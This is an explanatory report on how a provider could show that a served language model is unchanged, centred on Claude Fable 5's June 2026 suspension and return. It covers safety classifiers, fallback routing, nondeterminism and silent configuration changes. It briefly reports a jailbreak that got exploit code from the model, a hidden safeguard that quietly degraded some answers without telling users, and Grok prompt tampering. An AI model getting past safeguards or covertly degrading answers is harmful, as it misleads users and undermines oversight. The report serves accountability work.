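# Whether a provider can prove that a deployed language model is unchanged after a pause

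## What it means for a served model to be the same

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most of its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and then saved to files. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weight files of their leading models private. Customers send requests over the internet to an endpoint, which is an address together with a model name, and receive text back. They cannot tell from the text which files the machine had loaded.

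"The same model" can mean several things. A company may change what it serves without changing the name, or withdraw a model and bring it back, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, which it suspended on 12 June 2026 and restored on 1 July. Someone who then asks whether it is the same model may be asking whether the files are the same, whether a program built on it will still work, or whether it is still as good at finding security holes. These questions can have different answers because the weights are only one of the things that shape a reply.

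### The path of a request

When a user asks a Claude model in a chat app to find the bug in a piece of code, the model also receives a system prompt, a block of standing instructions from the provider about tone, current facts and conduct. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company updates this text periodically in its apps and that the updates do not apply to its API, the interface for other people's software. So the same question on the same day can reach the same weights with different instructions. Small edits to these instructions can have large effects. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) counts three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

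Before the model answers, a safety classifier, which is a smaller system that can block requests, may screen the request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, Fable 5 and several other Claude models have such classifiers, and a blocked request returns a normal response marked as a refusal, with the policy area named. The developer can then send the request to another Claude model, which is called fallback. If the provider makes the classifier stricter, some questions the model used to answer will be refused or answered by a different model, even though the weights haven't changed.

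A router picks the machine that handles each request. The provider can change the pool of machines, mix types of chip in it, or accidentally misconfigure some of them. Each machine holds the model's weights at some numerical precision, or number of bits per weight. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, called quantization, saves memory and money but slightly alters every calculation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions that some providers might quietly quantize models to cut costs. It is unclear whether a quantized model counts as the same, since the provider could truthfully claim that it had not retrained the model.

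The inference software that runs the calculation can change too. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Changelog* that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex ran about 40% faster because it had optimised this software, and added, "Model and model weights are unchanged." There is no particular reason to doubt that, but it doesn't establish whether the answers stayed exactly the same.

Current models also produce reasoning before the visible answer, and the reasoning budget is the amount of computation they may spend on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for the company's flagship model, lists five effort levels from "low" to "max". A user who picks none gets the default chosen by the provider. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that developers cannot switch off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, or fix its length in advance.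 The amount of reasoning varies from request to request.

The software then turns the model's calculations into words by sampling, which is explained below. A final classifier may check the words as they are generated. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes how such a classifier can stop an answer partway through.

The served configuration is everything on this path, including the weights. The provider can change most parts of it in an afternoon, without a training run.

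### Tokens, temperature and logprobs

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the next position in the text it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores to probabilities, draws one token, appends it, and starts again. If token *i* has the logit *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability at temperature *T* is

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

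If a vocabulary has two tokens with logits 2 and 1, the software samples the first about 73% of the time at temperature 1 and about 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, this probability approaches 100%. At "temperature zero", the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability at temperature 1. In the example, the two logprobs are about −0.31 and −1.31. They carry more information than the token itself because they show how likely it was to several decimal places, while seeing the first token come up shows only that it was likely.

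Providers decide how much customers can control sampling and see token probabilities, and they allow little of either for some recent models. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the page for customers who use the model through Amazon's cloud, requires the temperature to be 1.0 or unset. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra supports neither custom temperatures nor logprobs. Outside users therefore cannot request either model's single most likely answer.

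### Why identical requests get different answers

A served model's answers vary by design at temperature 1. Endpoints also give different answers to the same question at temperature zero, where one would expect a fixed answer. Horace He identified the main reason in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025).

Computers store most numbers with a limited count of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's forward calculation contains vast numbers of sums. Horace He argues that many engineers were mostly wrong to assume that these sums vary because the chip's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. The kernels, the small programs that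 carry out each operation on the chip, give bit-for-bit identical results when they receive an identical workload twice.

The difference comes from the workload. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the kernels split up their sums according to the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the server is, so another user's request arriving at the same moment can change the rounding in yours. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from a second team that works on serving software, likewise names varying batch size as the largest source of the problem. Changes in hardware or software versions add to it, since they may give a different value for the same sum.

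The numerical discrepancy is usually too small to affect the output. But when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. Thinking Machines Lab ran Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, 1,000 times at temperature zero on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used kernels rewritten to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

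Commercial endpoints show the same jitter. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and recorded the logprobs for the first token of the reply. The values fluctuated around a steady average.

A customer can learn almost nothing about the model by comparing one answer from before a pause with one from afterwards, whether or not they match. Only the frequencies of answers over many requests are informative.

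### Four continuity claims

A continuity claim is a claim that what a provider serves now matches what it served earlier. Four versions are worth keeping apart:

- *Same weights.* The trained numbers are identical to the earlier ones, every one of them.
- *Same served configuration.* The weights are identical, and so are the precision, inference software, system prompt, sampling settings, reasoning budget, classifiers and routing.
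- *Same output distribution.* For every prompt, each possible answer has the same probability as before. Chauvin and colleagues write this as P = Q, where P and Q are the distributions over answers at the two times.
- *Same capability within a stated margin.* On a named set of tasks, the score differs from the earlier score by less than an equivalence margin, a largest tolerable difference that the parties fixed in advance.

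If the served configuration is the same, the weights are the same by definition. The output distribution is also the same, provided that traffic is comparable. Traffic matters because other customers' requests affect the rounding, although they are not part of the configuration. If the Feynman endpoint became much busier, the split of 992 to 8 might shift slightly even if the provider changed nothing.

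The same output distribution in turn implies the same capability on any test that uses the same prompts and marking. Two measured scores will still differ by chance, which is one reason to allow a margin.

Identical weights guarantee almost nothing else about a served model. Adding "answer in French" to the system prompt changes nearly every answer. Putting a strict classifier in front of the model lowers its score on a test of hacking skill, perhaps to near zero, even though the weight files are unchanged. The capability is in a sense still there, because anyone who loads those weights on their own machine without the classifier gets the old score back, but customers of the endpoint do not. A capability claim therefore has to specify whether it concerns the weights or the service. For example, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as sharing the same capabilities, though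 they differ in their safety classifiers and in who may use them.

An identical output distribution also doesn't prove that the weights are identical. Swapping two of a neural network's internal units, along with all their connections, changes the weight file but not the function the network computes, apart from rounding. A provider would have little reason to do this. More realistically, an engineer might replace a piece of routing software with a faster one that sends every request to an equivalent machine, which changes the configuration but not the answers.

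The claim that a model has the same capability is the weakest of the four. Two models can each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly but fail on entirely different ones, so that on 40 questions one model is right and the other is wrong. Experiments support this. Chauvin and colleagues deleted varying fractions of the weights of five small open models and checked whether 100 multiple-choice algebra questions would reveal the damage. When the deleted share fell below about one weight in sixteen, the test no longer met the researchers' bar for reliable detection, even though they compared accuracy question by question, which is more sensitive than comparing total scores.

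### Pinned names and aliases

Providers make a kind of continuity promise through their model names. A pinned name always refers to one snapshot, a fixed set of weights saved at some point in training. The provider may point an alias at a new snapshot.

Anthropic's older model names include a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and the shorter `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and it recommended using specific versions in production. Names from the Claude 4.6 generation onward have no date and look like the old aliases, but Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes them as pinned and says the company "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". By that rule, `claude-fable-5` should have referred to the same snapshot before and after its suspension.

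"Configuration" there covers less than it seems to, because Anthropic later adds that the serving infrastructure, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change while the model's name stays the same. It expects the effect on behaviour to be minor, and tells customers who notice an unexpected difference that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. Customers therefore have Anthropic's word that the weights and some unlisted settings stay the same, but not that the served configuration or the output distribution does.

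OpenAI presents snapshots as a way to lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent", which sounds more like a promise about outputs. For GPT-6 Astra, it lists a single undated name, `gpt-6-astra`, as the default and only snapshot. OpenAI openly changes which model some other names refer to. It routes `gpt-5.6` to `gpt-5.6-sol`, and it regularly repoints `chat-latest` to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, most recently on 7 October 2026.

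Google sorts the names of its Gemini models into four types. A stable name points to a specific model that Google says "usually" does not change, which is not a guarantee. Customers may use preview names in production, and Google gives at least two weeks' notice before deprecating them. A "latest" name is an alias that Google switches to each new release, with two weeks' notice by email if the change would break things. Experimental names offer no stability.

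### Who needs which claim

A developer whose product runs on an endpoint needs usable answers to the product's own prompts, and the weights themselves hardly matter. The developer therefore wants the same output distribution on those prompts, but can often accept the same capability within a margin. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images. It kept the models' names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Although the fix was an improvement, a developer who had tuned a product around the fault would still have needed to know about it.

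A researcher repeating a published experiment needs the same output distribution on the published prompts, even years later. Ordinary endpoints cannot reproduce the text exactly, for the reasons He gives. Having the same weights would help a great deal if the researcher could run them under the original settings, but researchers cannot do this with closed models.

Safety evaluators are in the most complicated position. They need to know about the weights to judge what could happen if someone steals them or gets around the classifiers, and about the whole served configuration to judge what an ordinary user can do today. Confusing the two produces meaningless scores. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, maintains an evaluation tool called Inspect, whose documentation includes an example in which a hacking exercise runs on Fable 5 and passes to Claude Opus 4.8 whenever a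 classifier declines. The resulting score measures the two models and the classifier together. If it falls after a pause, the cause might be weaker weights, a stricter classifier or a different fallback, and an evaluator who does not know the configuration cannot tell which.

A regulator typically examines a model once before approving it and then, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, assumes that the endpoint keeps serving what was examined. If the approval rested partly on safeguards, proof that the weights are unchanged would not cover those safeguards, which are what the provider can most easily alter. The regulator needs the same served configuration, or at least the same weights with safeguards no weaker than before. It also needs evidence that does not depend on the provider's word. A customer may accept much less.

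## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with a restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes the two as one underlying model. Its safety report on both, *System Card* (2026), states more precisely that they have "the same underlying model weights". The general public received Fable 5 with classifiers that catch requests about hacking and most of biology and chemistry. Partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software, received Mythos 5 without the hacking classifiers.

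Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred every foreign national from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

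The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, and the public account of its reasons used here comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including its Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a commercial model.

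The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's apps and API on 1 July. For customers who use it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic promised only to restore access as quickly as possible, so the length of the pause depends on the endpoint.

On this account, the dispute was entirely about safeguards, and Anthropic resolved it by changing them. The served configuration after the suspension was therefore different from the one before it. Whether anything else changed remains an open question.

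### One name, several configurations

The name `claude-fable-5` has covered at least four configurations.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | What happened to a flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable 5's answers), plus a hidden safeguard on the development of frontier models | Opus 4.8 answered in the apps, and the API refused by default. Under the hidden safeguard, Fable 5 answered less well |
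| From about 11 June | A visible safeguard on frontier-model development replaced the hidden one | Opus 4.8 or a refusal, in all areas |
| 12 June to 1 July | No public service | |
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | Opus 4.8 or a refusal |
| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier, with a newer fallback model in place by then | Opus 5 or a refusal |

The launch documents show how much classifiers can change a model's scores even when its weights stay the same. Mythos 5, the model without the cybersecurity classifiers, scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development. Fable 5, the same model with the classifiers, made no progress on hacking tasks when flagged requests were blocked outright. With fallback on, Opus 4.8 handled those requests, so Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. An outsider who saw only these three results would probably guess that they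 came from three different models.

The hidden safeguard applied to requests about building frontier language models, such as the design of training infrastructure. Anthropic has since replaced the passage of the system card that described it, but the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) copied out the original. According to the original, Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to such requests less useful, without telling the user or handing the requests to another model. It would do this through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT).

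Prompt modification changes the model's input text. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal calculations as it runs, which changes the output without changing the weight files. PEFT trains a small set of new or altered weights that are used alongside the original ones. If Anthropic used PEFT here, then even on the first day some requests to `claude-fable-5` ran on different weights from the rest. Anthropic named these three methods only as examples, so it is unclear which it used. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

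Researchers objected strongly. On Wednesday 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 "starting this week". A message from its developer account, which Willison also reproduced, added that one part of the API would start returning reasons for these refusals within "the next few days". Anthropic may not have finished the change before the suspension on Friday evening. The baseline for comparing the restored model with "the original" is therefore only a little over three days long, with a change of safeguards partway through.

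Fallback gives the provider another way to change the answers users receive without changing the model. According to the system card, the fallback in Anthropic's apps is the most recent Claude Opus model, so a new Opus release changes what some Fable 5 users receive even if Fable 5 itself is not updated. By August, the apps' fallback had moved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. On the API, developers may retry a refused Fable 5 request on either Opus model, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*.

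Anthropic also added an API option, in a version dated 1 July, that lets the company choose the fallback model based on the type of refusal. It does not publish each model's routing in the API's list of models, and it can revise its recommendations without a change to the customer's code. The API documentation listed four named categories of refusal in June and now lists a fifth, which covers other areas of the usage policy.

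After tightening its safeguards in July, Anthropic loosened those for biology in August. At launch it had blocked almost all biology questions as a precaution. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company rewrote the rules behind the classifier, retrained it, and found in its own tests that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. But a question about a blood test, which might well have been answered by an Opus model in July, would more likely have reached Fable 5 in mid-August. For someone asking that question, the service changed more in August, when there was no pause, than it did between June and July.

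Anthropic kept the same name throughout, which is consistent with its rule that classifiers may change under a pinned name. But in a footnote to the launch post, it wrote that the safeguards "are what distinguish the two models (Fable and Mythos)". Anthropic therefore treated different safeguards on the same weights as a reason for a second name in June but not in July. I don't think customers can infer much from the name beyond what the versioning policy promises about weights.

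### What Anthropic claimed on the return

The redeployment statement mainly describes the safeguards. Anthropic says that it worked with the government to train a classifier aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report, and that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic adds that, in a very small fraction of cases, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

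That figure measures how the new classifier handles only one jailbreak technique, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it is based on. Anthropic describes the classifier's drawback as "flagging benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging tasks" but doesn't say how often this happens. At launch, it had said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. With a matching figure for July, customers would have known how often they were now getting Opus 4.8 instead of the model they had chosen.

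The statement also cites the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from both before and after the pause and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, but it is still useful evidence because the government had just taken the model off the market over this issue and CAISI had tested both sets of safeguards. However, it only concerns how hard the safeguards are to get past. A good classifier could be used with any model, so its strength is no evidence about the model's weights.

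Anthropic does not state in the text that the weights it served on 1 July were the same as those it served on 12 June, and it gives no capability scores from before and after the pause. The statement that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "share the same underlying model" is about how the two products relate to each other. It does not establish that Fable 5 was unchanged after the pause, though it could be misread that way.

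Even if Anthropic changed only Fable 5's safeguards, the weights could also have changed, because Anthropic lists training the model to decline dangerous requests among its defences. Strengthening that defence would require training the model further and serving a new snapshot. The statement mentions a new classifier but no such training, which is decent evidence that there was none.

Anthropic's versioning policy is further indirect evidence, because it rules out new weights under an existing name. The company also speaks throughout of restoring access and making the models available again. It had just spent two weeks arguing that the model was safe to sell as it was, and retraining it would have seemed inconsistent with that argument. My guess is that the weights were the same, but I inferred this from policy and motive. A news article that calls the core model unchanged is repeating the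 same inference unless it has a source who checked. Claims that the model changed have no better support. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*, an article on users' reactions to the return, refers to "the updated model", but the only update it describes is to the classifier.

Anthropic's later documents do not obviously settle whether the model was unchanged after the pause. The company added notices of the suspension and the return to the launch post, but they cover only access. The system card's change log has entries for 11 and 25 June but none for the return. The August post is about the biology classifier. In the system card for the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that they "meet or exceed the cybersecurity performance of Claude Mythos 5". A comparison of new models with an old one would help answer the question only if it included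 dated runs of the old model from before and after the pause.

Anthropic could have produced better evidence. It requires 30-day retention of all traffic to these models, for safety purposes only, so on 1 July it should still have held nearly all the requests and answers from the launch days. It could also run the model without a classifier, as Mythos 5, and repeat any test from the system card. A short table of old and new scores would have supported the claim customers care about most, though it would not have proved that the weights were identical.

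### BridgeMind's rerun

The most specific public claim that Fable 5 came back worse is from BridgeMind, a group that runs coding benchmarks. It repeated its tests after the model returned, and IBTimes UK reported the results. The debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, and the score for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) fell from 73.6 to 38.4. Scores for avoiding invented facts also fell. BridgeMind concluded, "This is not the model that got banned," and blamed the new safeguards for "falling back to Opus 4.8" on far too many tasks.

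IBTimes UK noted that nobody had independently verified the results and that Anthropic had not publicly responded. The article does not give the number of tasks, the reasoning effort, the endpoint, or the score given to a refusal.

Suppose that each score is an average over tasks, marked out of 100, and that the tasks the classifier left alone scored exactly as before. The whole fall then comes from the affected tasks. Let *A* be the old average over all tasks and *N* the new one. Let *a* be the old average on the affected tasks alone, *s* their new average, and *f* their share of the total. Then

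$$A - N = f\,(a - s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{A - N}{a - s}$$

If the affected tasks were typical, *a* equals *A*, which is the same as assuming that the unaffected tasks averaged 86.2 on debugging both before and after. If the affected tasks now score zero, *f* is 60.3/86.2, or about 70%, for debugging and 35.2/73.6, or about 48%, for refactoring. If a fallback model earned some marks on them, the classifier must have affected more tasks to produce the same fall:

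| New average on affected tasks | Share of debugging tasks affected | Share of refactoring tasks affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 48% |
| 10 | 79% | 55% |
| 20 | 91% | 66% |
| 25 | 99% | 72% |

The shares in the first row are minimums only if the affected tasks were typical. If Fable 5 used to get full marks on the tasks the classifier caught, catching 60% of debugging tasks and 35% of refactoring tasks would be enough.

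A classifier could conceivably affect 70% of ordinary debugging tasks, even though the launch safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, because a coding agent may send dozens of requests to finish one task and a single flag can disrupt the rest of it. If a classifier flagged 3% of requests independently, it would flag at least one in about 70% of tasks that took 40 requests each. According to the June version of Anthropic's documentation, once a conversation has fallen back, later requests in it that allow fallback can also go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. In that version, this applied only to answers returned whole, not to those streamed word by word. Debugging also resembles the hunt for vulnerabilities that the new classifier was meant to stop.

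If Opus 4.8 really was handling the flagged tasks, the size of the fall is harder to explain. Assuming those tasks were typical, in the extreme case the classifier affected every debugging task, and Opus 4.8 averaged 25.9 where Fable 5 had averaged 86.2. The two models are much closer on other coding tests. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports basic solve rates of 46.5% for Fable 5 and 39.8% for Opus 4.8 on a set of realistic software tasks. Those tasks are different, and gaps can vary between benchmarks, but the gap of about 60 points on debugging is much larger than the gap of about 7 points there.

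It seems more likely to me that many of BridgeMind's flagged requests got no answer and scored zero. On the API, a flagged request is refused unless the developer has set up fallback. Even then, the request is still refused if the model has already used certain tools on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, or if the fallback model is overloaded. BridgeMind's description mentions fallback but not refusals, so this is a guess about its setup.

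Ehrenberg's post appeared on 7 July, six days after the return, when Fable 5 had just taken first place on one of the benchmark's measures. This doesn't rebut BridgeMind, because the post has no earlier Fable 5 score for comparison and its publication date doesn't establish when the tests were run. If they were run after 1 July, the results suggest that Fable 5 was still answering a good share of coding tasks itself.

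This evidence fits both fallback and changed weights, because there is only one equation for several unknowns. If Anthropic had served a badly damaged copy of the weights and no classifier had fired, every task would count as affected, *f* would be 1, and a debugging average of 25.9 would still satisfy the equation. A lower default reasoning effort or a fault in BridgeMind's test software could also produce the same result. The
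 statement "This is not the model that got banned" is true of the served configuration, which Anthropic had openly changed, but these numbers don't support it as a claim about the weights.

The same IBTimes UK article reports screenshots in which the restored model's reasoning contained outbursts such as "GRRR" and "PHEW". IBTimes UK could not verify the screenshots. Even if genuine, they are weak evidence of a change, because Anthropic had already said in June that the model's reasoning text was denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

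### The records that would help

BridgeMind could have narrowed this down a good deal from its own logs, if it used the API and kept them. Anthropic returns several pieces of information with each response:

- A refusal has the stop reason `refusal` and usually a category, such as `cyber`.
- The `model` field names the model that wrote the answer. If Opus 4.8 took over, the field reads `claude-opus-4-8`.
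- With server-side fallback, a list called `usage.iterations` has an entry for every model that tried the request, including one that declined.
- A `fallback` block marks the place in the answer where one model stopped and another began.

Testers can easily miss some switches to the fallback model. When a conversation is already stuck on the fallback model, no model declines the new request, so there is no `fallback` block and testers have to detect the switch from other fields. When the classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, the opening message still names Fable 5, and the record of the switch comes later. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records which model served each generation, so testers have less to check themselves.

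With these records a tester can sort the tasks into two groups: those that Fable 5 completed alone in both runs, and those in which a refusal or another model intervened. If the first group kept its scores, the classifier accounts for the fall. If the first group got worse too, something else changed, and the tester has to look at reasoning effort, software, precision and weights. (How many tasks and repeats such a comparison needs is a subject for the section on capability evaluations.)

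The number of affected tasks would be informative even without the scores, because a classifier that affects 10% of tasks cannot lower an average out of 100 by more than 10 points. If BridgeMind had found a refusal or a fallback in only 10% of its debugging tasks, at least 50 of the 60 lost points would have needed another explanation, and there would have been serious reason to suspect that the model had changed. If it had found them in 80% of tasks, the classifier could have accounted for the whole drop.

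These fields are Anthropic's own report of what its servers did. They can reveal a misunderstanding between an honest provider and its customers, which is probably what happened here, but they can't show whether a provider has falsified the `model` field. In its first days, Fable 5's hidden safeguard was also designed to give users no sign that it had acted.

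## How a served model changes while its name stays the same

Anthropic announced most of the changes to Fable 5's safeguards around the time it made them. Users of other models have often had to notice a change themselves and then wait for the provider to confirm it. A silent update is a change to the served configuration that the provider makes without telling users at the time. Version drift is a broader term for any change over time in how an endpoint behaves under the same name, including unintended changes. Which part of the configuration changed determines who could have noticed and where they would have had to look.

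### Reasoning effort

From early March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported that it had become worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a senior director at the chip company AMD, who wrote on GitHub that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving money or computing power for its Mythos models, but Anthropic denied both.

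Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes. The simplest came on 4 March, when the company lowered the default reasoning effort for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 from high to medium. At high effort, the models sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, the models were slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks. A message in the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April and called the decision to lower it the wrong tradeoff.

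The same document contains the sentence "We never intentionally degrade our models." This is consistent with the deliberate move to medium effort if "models" means the weights, or what a developer gets by choosing the effort level directly. But the provider deliberately gave paying Claude Code users who left the settings alone a less capable service to make it faster.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had already acknowledged the lower default in mid-April, as Fortune (2026) reported. He also pointed to a change from February, when Opus 4.6 began setting its own amount of reasoning for each task. According to the blog VibeCodeHQ, he added that a separate update had stopped the program from storing the model's reasoning in transcripts on the user's computer, though the reasoning still happened on the server. A user who measured reasoning by the length of those transcripts would have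 seen it disappear. The complainants were right that something had changed, but some of their measurements may have reflected the change in storage rather than a drop in reasoning.

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship before GPT-6 Astra, had a similar episode in July 2026, which OpenAI explained in less detail. According to users, a hidden setting fell from 960 to 128, which they took to be a cut in the model's reasoning budget. The head of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, confirmed that the company had run a temporary experiment, which it has since reversed. Even if those numbers are right, they don't establish that the model did less than a seventh of its former reasoning, because a lower limit only affects tasks that would have exceeded it.

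The experiment's timing is compatible with a cost-saving test and with several other explanations. In mid-July, OpenAI reported stronger demand for Sol than it had expected, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Temporarily Expands GPT-5.6 Sol Access for Paid Users* (2026), so a shortage of computing power may have prompted the experiment. But the company responded to the demand by temporarily lifting a usage limit for paying subscribers, which would be odd if capacity were very tight.

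Settings of this kind can change a capability score substantially. OpenAI found that Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, and then turned on two options in its API. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available as it played, and the other condensed a long history so that the model could continue. Scores on the public games tripled. A tester who left these options off before a pause and turned them on afterwards could therefore report a large improvement in a model whose weights had not changed.

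### The program around the model

Claude Code runs on the user's computer and assembles the requests that go to the model. It normally includes the model's earlier reasoning, so that the model has the reasons for its earlier edits. On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, because resending it would cost extra. But a bug caused Claude Code to clear it on every later turn of the session.

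The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. Some also complained that they were reaching their usage limits faster. Anthropic attributes this to the same bug, saying the shortened requests no longer matched the copies in its cache, so the model had to process more text from scratch.

The bug had got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

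According to Anthropic, none of this affected the API. If that is right, a researcher who sent the same test prompts to Opus 4.6 over the API throughout March and April would have found nothing wrong, while a programmer using Opus 4.6 in Claude Code was getting worse results. A continuity test meant to check users' complaints therefore has to run through the product those users were using.

### The system prompt

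The third change was an instruction that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April, alongside the release of Opus 4.7. The model was to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality.

While investigating the other complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. An individual user probably could not have detected a 3% drop just by using the models.

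The Grok incidents were much easier to spot. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the three prompt changes in 2025 to rogue employees or bad updates. In February, users who opened Grok's visible reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Grok's developer, xAI, said an employee had added it without asking anyone. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing its system prompts. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI said a faulty update, separate from the underlying language model, had been live for 16 hours.

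Grok replies in public, and its behaviour in May and July was so bizarre that thousands of people could see the problem within hours. Publishing the prompts was a reasonable response because outsiders can now read the instructions and object to them, but they still have to trust that the model receives the published text.

### Servers and software

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of changes that nobody intended. Three faults overlapped in August and September 2025:

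| Fault | Models affected | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | Worse answers from servers set up for very long inputs |
| Misconfigured token generation | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August–2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
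| Bug in choosing the most probable tokens | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 | From late August; rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | The software sometimes dropped the best token |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so a user sent to the wrong server was likely to stay there for follow-up requests.

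Misrouting was much rarer on Amazon's and Google's clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. At the end of August, two people could have accurately reported very different experiences of the same model under the same name.

A repair exposed the token-choosing bug. Claude's software discards very improbable tokens before it samples. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that on Google's TPU chips, the software occasionally discarded the most probable token too, because two parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they fixed the precision problem itself. They didn't know that the workaround had also been masking a bug in a shortcut for finding the top tokens. This shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results,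 but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic then replaced the shortcut with an exact method. It warned that this method might include slightly different tokens near the cut-off and that a few customers might need to adjust their settings. So even after the repair, the output distribution probably differed slightly from the one before the fault.

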